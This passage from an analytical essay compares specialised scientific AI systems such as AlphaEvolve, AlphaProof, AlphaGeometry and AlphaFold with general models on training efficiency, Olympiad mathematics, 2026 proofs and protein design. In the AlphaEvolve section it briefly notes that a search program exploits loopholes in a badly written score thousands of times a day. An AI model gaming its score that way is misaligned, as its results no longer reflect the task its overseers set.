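1. It picks some of the better programs found so far and puts them in a prompt.
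2. Gemini models propose changes. The fast model, Flash, supplies many ideas, and the stronger one, Pro, supplies fewer and better ones.
3. The evaluator runs each new program and scores it.
4. A database stores the results, and the best ones become material for the next prompts.

*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes a search in which language models generate variations of programs and an evaluator determines their fitness. The language models do not learn during the search, so all the progress accumulates in the programs.

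Google used AlphaEvolve to improve a basic routine in Gemini's training that splits large matrix multiplications into smaller pieces. AlphaEvolve found a better way to split them, which made the routine 23% faster and cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. If "23% faster" means 1.23 times as much work per second, the routine's running time fell by $1-1/1.23=19\%$, so it must have taken up about 5% of total training time. Eliminating that running time entirely would therefore have saved only about 5%.

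AlphaEvolve's 1% improvement saves a lot of money when the bill is very large, but it is a small step for AI. Genewein and colleagues estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows about threefold a year, so reaching a given performance takes a third of the computing power it took a year earlier. At that rate, ordinary research delivers a 1% improvement roughly every three days, and about 110 of them compound to a year of progress. Genewein and colleagues attribute most of the past gains to many small changes that add up, and AlphaEvolve's contribution is at least of that kind.

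The same system found a scheduling rule that recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources, and it sped up one implementation of attention by up to 32.5%. By May 2026, according to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), Google was regularly using it to design its next TPUs. It also found better rules for managing a cache in two days, a task that had previously taken people months. The update gives no newer figure for Gemini's training time, but it reports that Klarna, a payments company, doubled the training speed of one of its largest transformers. Gains that large are probably easier to find in code that fewer specialists have already worked on.

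AlphaEvolve is known partly for its results in mathematics. Multiplying two 2-by-2 matrices, or grids of numbers, ordinarily takes 8 multiplications, but in 1969 Volker Strassen found a method that takes 7. A 4-by-4 matrix is a 2-by-2 grid of blocks, so applying Strassen's method to the blocks and again within them takes $7\times7=49$ multiplications instead of 64. AlphaEvolve found a method that takes 48 and works for complex numbers. AlphaTensor, a DeepMind program from 2022 built solely for matrix multiplication using AlphaZero's approach, had beaten 49 only in binary arithmetic. Google DeepMind also tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open problems in mathematics. It matched the best known solution in about 75% of cases and improved on it in 20%.

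But AlphaEvolve is mostly Gemini plus a search loop, so it could equally count as a general model that helps improve its own training. AlphaFold and AlphaTensor's trained network contributed nothing to the 1%. People also had to decide what to optimise, and a program that finds loopholes in a badly written score will exploit them thousands of times a day. Most of Google DeepMind's mathematical experiments took only hours to set up, but *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months working out which constraints and scores would steer AlphaEvolve to valid solutions.

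### Does scientific data teach general skills?

Training models on mathematics probably improves their other skills. Mathematical text helps small models with programming, and RL on maths problems improved some other skills in experiments by Huan and colleagues, though the gains were less consistent in later experiments.

Training on formal logic also seems to help. In 2024 Terufumi Morishita and colleagues at Hitachi gave language models extra training on computer-generated chains of deduction, with arbitrary content so that the models couldn't rely on facts they already knew. A version of Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters gained up to 30 points on tests of logic, up to 10 on mathematics and programming, and 5 on a broad collection of reasoning tasks. One would expect smaller gains on tasks less like the training if the skill transferred only partly. The exercises were in English, so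 the study doesn't show whether proofs written for a computer would have the same effect.

No published experiment seems to have tested whether training on protein or DNA sequences improves a language model's reasoning outside biology. Such an experiment would compare two models trained on the same text, only one of which was also trained on biological sequences, and would account for the extra computing power. In the closest study, from 2025, Nathan Breslow and colleagues tested Evo 2, a model trained only on DNA, on abstract pattern puzzles encoded as strings of DNA letters. Evo 2 got better at the puzzles as the prompt included more examples, much as language models did. Surprisingly, predicting DNA can teach a network to pick up a new pattern from examples. But language models already learn to do that from text, so the result doesn't show that they would gain anything from DNA.

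Training on biological data seems less likely than training on proofs to improve a model's general abilities. Proofs contain steps, such as splitting a problem into cases, that are also useful in programming or planning. A protein sequence records what survived evolution, and it's hard to see what a model could learn from it that would help with a legal argument.

### Money, people and credibility

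This channel is the hardest to test because nobody can observe what would have happened without AlphaFold. Its success certainly brought prestige, including the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, which Hassabis and John Jumper, who led the AlphaFold team, shared with David Baker. Governments have also become interested. Yu points to a European Commission strategy for AI in science from October 2025 and to the White House's Genesis Mission a month later.

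Scientific prestige doesn't automatically bring funding for general models. Some of the money that AlphaFold attracted went to Isomorphic Labs, which uses AI to look for drugs. Genewein and colleagues estimate that spending on AI hardware has grown about 2.5 times a year for a decade, and that growth began well before AlphaFold 2. The commercial race among the large laboratories took off after ChatGPT. AlphaFold may have helped Hassabis argue for resources inside Google, but general chatbots had a much more obvious market.

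Researchers' careers are more convincing evidence of a link between scientific systems and general models. David Silver's reputation from AlphaGo, AlphaZero and AlphaProof helps explain why investors value his company, Ineffable Intelligence, at $5 billion before it has published results. Thang Luong, one of the developers of AlphaGeometry, later led Google DeepMind's work on Gemini for the 2025 Mathematical Olympiad.

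### The Mathematical Olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad offers the clearest comparison between specialised and general systems, because both have been scored on it in nearly the same way. School students attempt six problems, worth seven points each, in two sessions of four and a half hours each.

DeepMind's AlphaGeometry, which Trieu Trinh and colleagues described in *Nature* in January 2024, proves geometry theorems by combining a symbolic engine with a language model. The engine uses fixed rules to derive everything that follows from the known facts. If this doesn't produce a proof, the language model adds something to the diagram. For example, a proof that a triangle with two equal sides has two equal angles can use the midpoint of the base, which splits the triangle into two with matching sides. The team made 100 million training examples by generating random diagrams,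 deriving facts about them, and tracing each fact back to what it depended on. AlphaGeometry solved 25 of 30 past Olympiad problems, compared with 10 for the best earlier program. Its successor, AlphaGeometry 2, used a language model based on Gemini and a much faster symbolic engine.

AlphaProof handled algebra and number theory. It works in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof, so it has a perfectly verifiable reward. Thomas Hubert and colleagues published the method in *Nature* in 2025:

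1. A Gemini model translated about a million problems from ordinary language into Lean, making some 80 million formal statements. Many were mistranslations, but a mistranslated problem is still something to practise on.
2. A network tried to prove or disprove them, using a search like AlphaZero's with proof steps in place of moves. Each step costs one point, which favours short proofs.
3. Lean checked the results, and the network trained on the proofs it had found.
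4. For the hardest problems, AlphaProof made many variations of the problem itself and trained on those before trying again.

AlphaProof's search differs from AlphaZero's in that a proof step can split a goal into several, all of which need proofs. To show that $n^2+n$ is always even, a program might treat even and odd $n$ separately. If one case needs two more steps and the other needs three, AlphaProof scores the position by the longer branch, because the proof is incomplete until both cases are solved.

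In July 2024 the two systems together solved four of the six problems. General language models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI followed a year later.

| | AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 (2024) | Gemini Deep Think (2025) | OpenAI's experimental model (2025) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Type | specialised | general | general |
| Input | problems that people had translated into formal language | ordinary language | ordinary language |
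| Time | up to three days for a problem | the contest's limit | the contest's limit |
| Score out of 42 | 28 | 35 | 35 |
| Standard | silver, one point below gold | gold | gold |

(In the conversation with Manyika, Hassabis describes Deep Think as translating problems into a formal language and building a verified proof. That fits AlphaProof, whose paper the published conversation cites at that point. Google DeepMind's announcement in 2025 said that Deep Think had worked in ordinary language from start to finish.)

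The specialised systems kept one advantage, since proofs in Lean need no human marker. The 2025 models were much broader and could do everyday tasks that AlphaProof could not, such as explaining a recipe. The year in between also provides the best available example of a scientific system contributing to a general one. Google said it had trained Deep Think with new RL techniques on data that included theorem proving, and some of the same people worked on it. How much that contributed is unknown, because Google published no ablation. OpenAI reached the same score without AlphaProof or AlphaGeometry, so neither was necessary.

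### The 2026 proofs

By 2026, AI systems were proving results that professional mathematicians had failed to prove. Genewein and colleagues mention a single batch of hundreds of mathematical manuscripts, many with versions in Lean. Two results from November are among the best of this work.

The Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture implies that, to answer yes-or-no questions on most random inputs, a quantum computer can't get by with looking at its input exponentially fewer times than an ordinary computer. The Quantum Insider reported in *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (2026) that the startup Physical Superintelligence found a proof on the third day of a run of a research system built around an unreleased Anthropic model. Scott Aaronson, one of the two people who posed the conjecture, wrote on his blog that experts had gone through the proof and understood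 it.

The conjecture VP ≠ VNP, which had been open since the late 1970s, concerns the difficulty of computing two similar quantities, the determinant and the permanent of a square grid of numbers. For a 2-by-2 grid with rows $(a,b)$ and $(c,d)$, the determinant is $ad-bc$ and the permanent is $ad+bc$. For a 20-by-20 grid, both are sums of about $2.4\times10^{18}$ terms. The minus signs in the determinant allow so much cancellation that a computer can find it in a few thousand steps, while the best known methods for the permanent take millions. Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs that, over ordinary numbers, the number of additions and multiplications needed for the permanent must grow faster than any power of the grid's size. Aaronson reported both proofs in November 2026, and both have versions in Lean.

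Neither proof is known to have used AlphaProof's network, but both used Lean and the large library of formal mathematics that volunteers had written for it. In mathematics, then, general models have largely taken over the work of a specialised prover, but they still rely on a narrow program to check their proofs.

### Are famous problems a good test?

On 11 September 2026, 25 Fields medallists published a declaration called "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics". It appeared a week after AI had solved one of the biggest open problems in the subject, according to Howlett's *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion*. The medallists don't deny what the systems can do. 第一财经's *25位菲尔兹奖得主联合警告* (2026), a Chinese news report, sets out their argument. Mathematicians value a famous problem because solving it usually takes a new idea, which others then discuss, simplify and eventually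 teach to undergraduates. Solving problems is therefore a means to understanding and a proxy for it. If companies race to produce true-or-false verdicts, they can solve more problems without producing new ideas, and they may also spoil the problems on which students learn to do research.

Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, replies in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026) that the objections "will not age well". He agrees that understanding is the point, but argues that mathematicians have changed their idea of it before. The classification of finite simple groups fills thousands of pages, more than any one person can fully absorb. Groups of mathematicians could interpret AI proofs in the same way.

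The declaration's concern that speed could harm mathematics seems right, and Nguyen doesn't really answer the point about students. The declaration is weaker as an argument about AI, because a correct proof of VP ≠ VNP requires a very long chain of sound reasoning whether or not anyone learns from it. However, a list of famous problems doesn't establish general ability, since each one came with a precise statement and a way to check the answer.

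Hassabis makes a related distinction between solving a great problem and posing one. He cites the Riemann hypothesis as a conjecture that AI could not yet have proposed. To test for that kind of creativity, he suggests training a model only on what people knew in 1910 and seeing whether it arrives at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915.

### General models try protein design

Biology lacks a checker like Lean, so it is a harder test of whether general models can replace systems such as AlphaFold. The closest comparison is OpenAI's November 2026 study, announced in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*. The task was the reverse of AlphaFold's, since a designer starts with what a new protein should do and has to find a shape and a sequence for it. In this study, the new protein had to bind to a target protein, which is how many medicines work.

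*OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, describes the two rounds of laboratory tests. In the first, GPT-6.2 received the 3D structures of five targets. For one of them, it first proposed how the two proteins might touch, then wrote and ran code to find shapes and amino acids that would support the contact. Specialised models generated the final sequences and selected which candidates to test. Of 322 designs, 35 (10.9%) showed signs of binding, including at least one for every target.

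The second round was easier because it started from proteins that already worked. The models rewrote the binding loops of six nanobodies (small antibodies), and 128 of 182 new versions bound. 179 of 272 redesigned fragments of medical antibodies still bound.

A few months earlier, Anthropic had tried a different approach, described in *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026). Claude chose where on each target the proteins should bind, used publicly available specialist models to generate shapes and sequences, predicted how each design would fit its target, and picked 30 designs per target. People approved its requests for access but otherwise did not intervene. Outside laboratories found that 354 of the 1,320 designs bound their targets, with at least one success for 14 of the 15 targets.

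| System | Who or what made the shapes | Share of designs that bound |
| --- | --- | --- |
| RFdiffusion, original paper | specialist model | 19% |
| GPT-6.2 | general model writing code | 10.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, all targets in one session | specialist models that Claude ran | 22.6% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, all targets in one session | specialist models that Claude ran | 26.7% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, one target per session | specialist models that Claude ran | 35.1% |

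These rates are not directly comparable. *OpenAI Says GPT-6 Can Design Proteins* (Faisal, 2026) lists OpenAI's five targets, four of which Anthropic also used, but the laboratories and the other targets differed. The choice of targets matters a great deal because Claude's success rate ranged from 0% to 90% depending on the target. None of its 90 designs for maltose-binding protein, which has a smooth surface with little to hold on to, definitely worked. Anthropic puts the typical rate for such projects at 10 to 15%, so GPT-6.2 did about as well as an ordinary project. It did somewhat worse than RFdiffusion had in 2023.

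### Replacing narrow systems or using them

OpenAI's result is still notable because a general-purpose model performed the protein-design step that RFdiffusion was built for. An unreleased OpenAI model has since outperformed RFdiffusion on MotifBench, a computer test of designing proteins around a required feature. 43.7% of its designs met the requirements, compared with 27.8% for RFdiffusion, while GPT-6.2 scored slightly below RFdiffusion. No laboratory has yet confirmed those designs.

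But the general model had not replaced the whole chain. Specialist models chose which candidates to test, which usually means predicting whether a design will fold and bind as intended, the kind of work AlphaFold does. Without an ablation, it's also unclear how much GPT-6.2's reasoning contributed. A fair check would be to feed crude shapes from a simple program into the same sequence and selection models and measure how many of those designs bind. If 8% did, the 10.9% would look much less impressive.

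Mathematics was easier for general models to take over than protein science, because people have written down a huge amount of mathematical reasoning and Lean can check an answer with almost no computation. Much of what AlphaFold learned comes from experimental structures and evolutionary patterns in millions of protein sequences, and is not in any textbook. Testing a new protein design also takes a laboratory weeks.

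A narrow model also takes little compute to run. AlphaFold can predict a protein structure in seconds, and DeepMind predicted about 200 million structures within a year. Even a general model that could work out a protein's shape by reasoning would do better to call AlphaFold. OpenAI seems to see a continuing market for specialised models. Its *Introducing GPT-Rosalind* describes a reasoning model built for the life sciences, which the company made available worldwide to eligible organisations in September 2026.

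If general models keep using narrow ones as tools, then AlphaFold and its descendants do extend what a general system can achieve, but it is harder to say how much credit the general model deserves. In one test, 40% of Mythos Preview's designs bound to RBX1, a protein that helps cells destroy other proteins, compared with 3.7% of the entries in an earlier public competition. Mythos Preview may have used the tools with better judgement than the competitors, but it also had up to 2,500 hours on high-end chips for that one target, a 30,000-token prompt full of advice, and perhaps newer tools. Giving the same tools and computing time to a human specialist, and to a simple script that makes no decisions, would show how much of the difference came from Mythos Preview.
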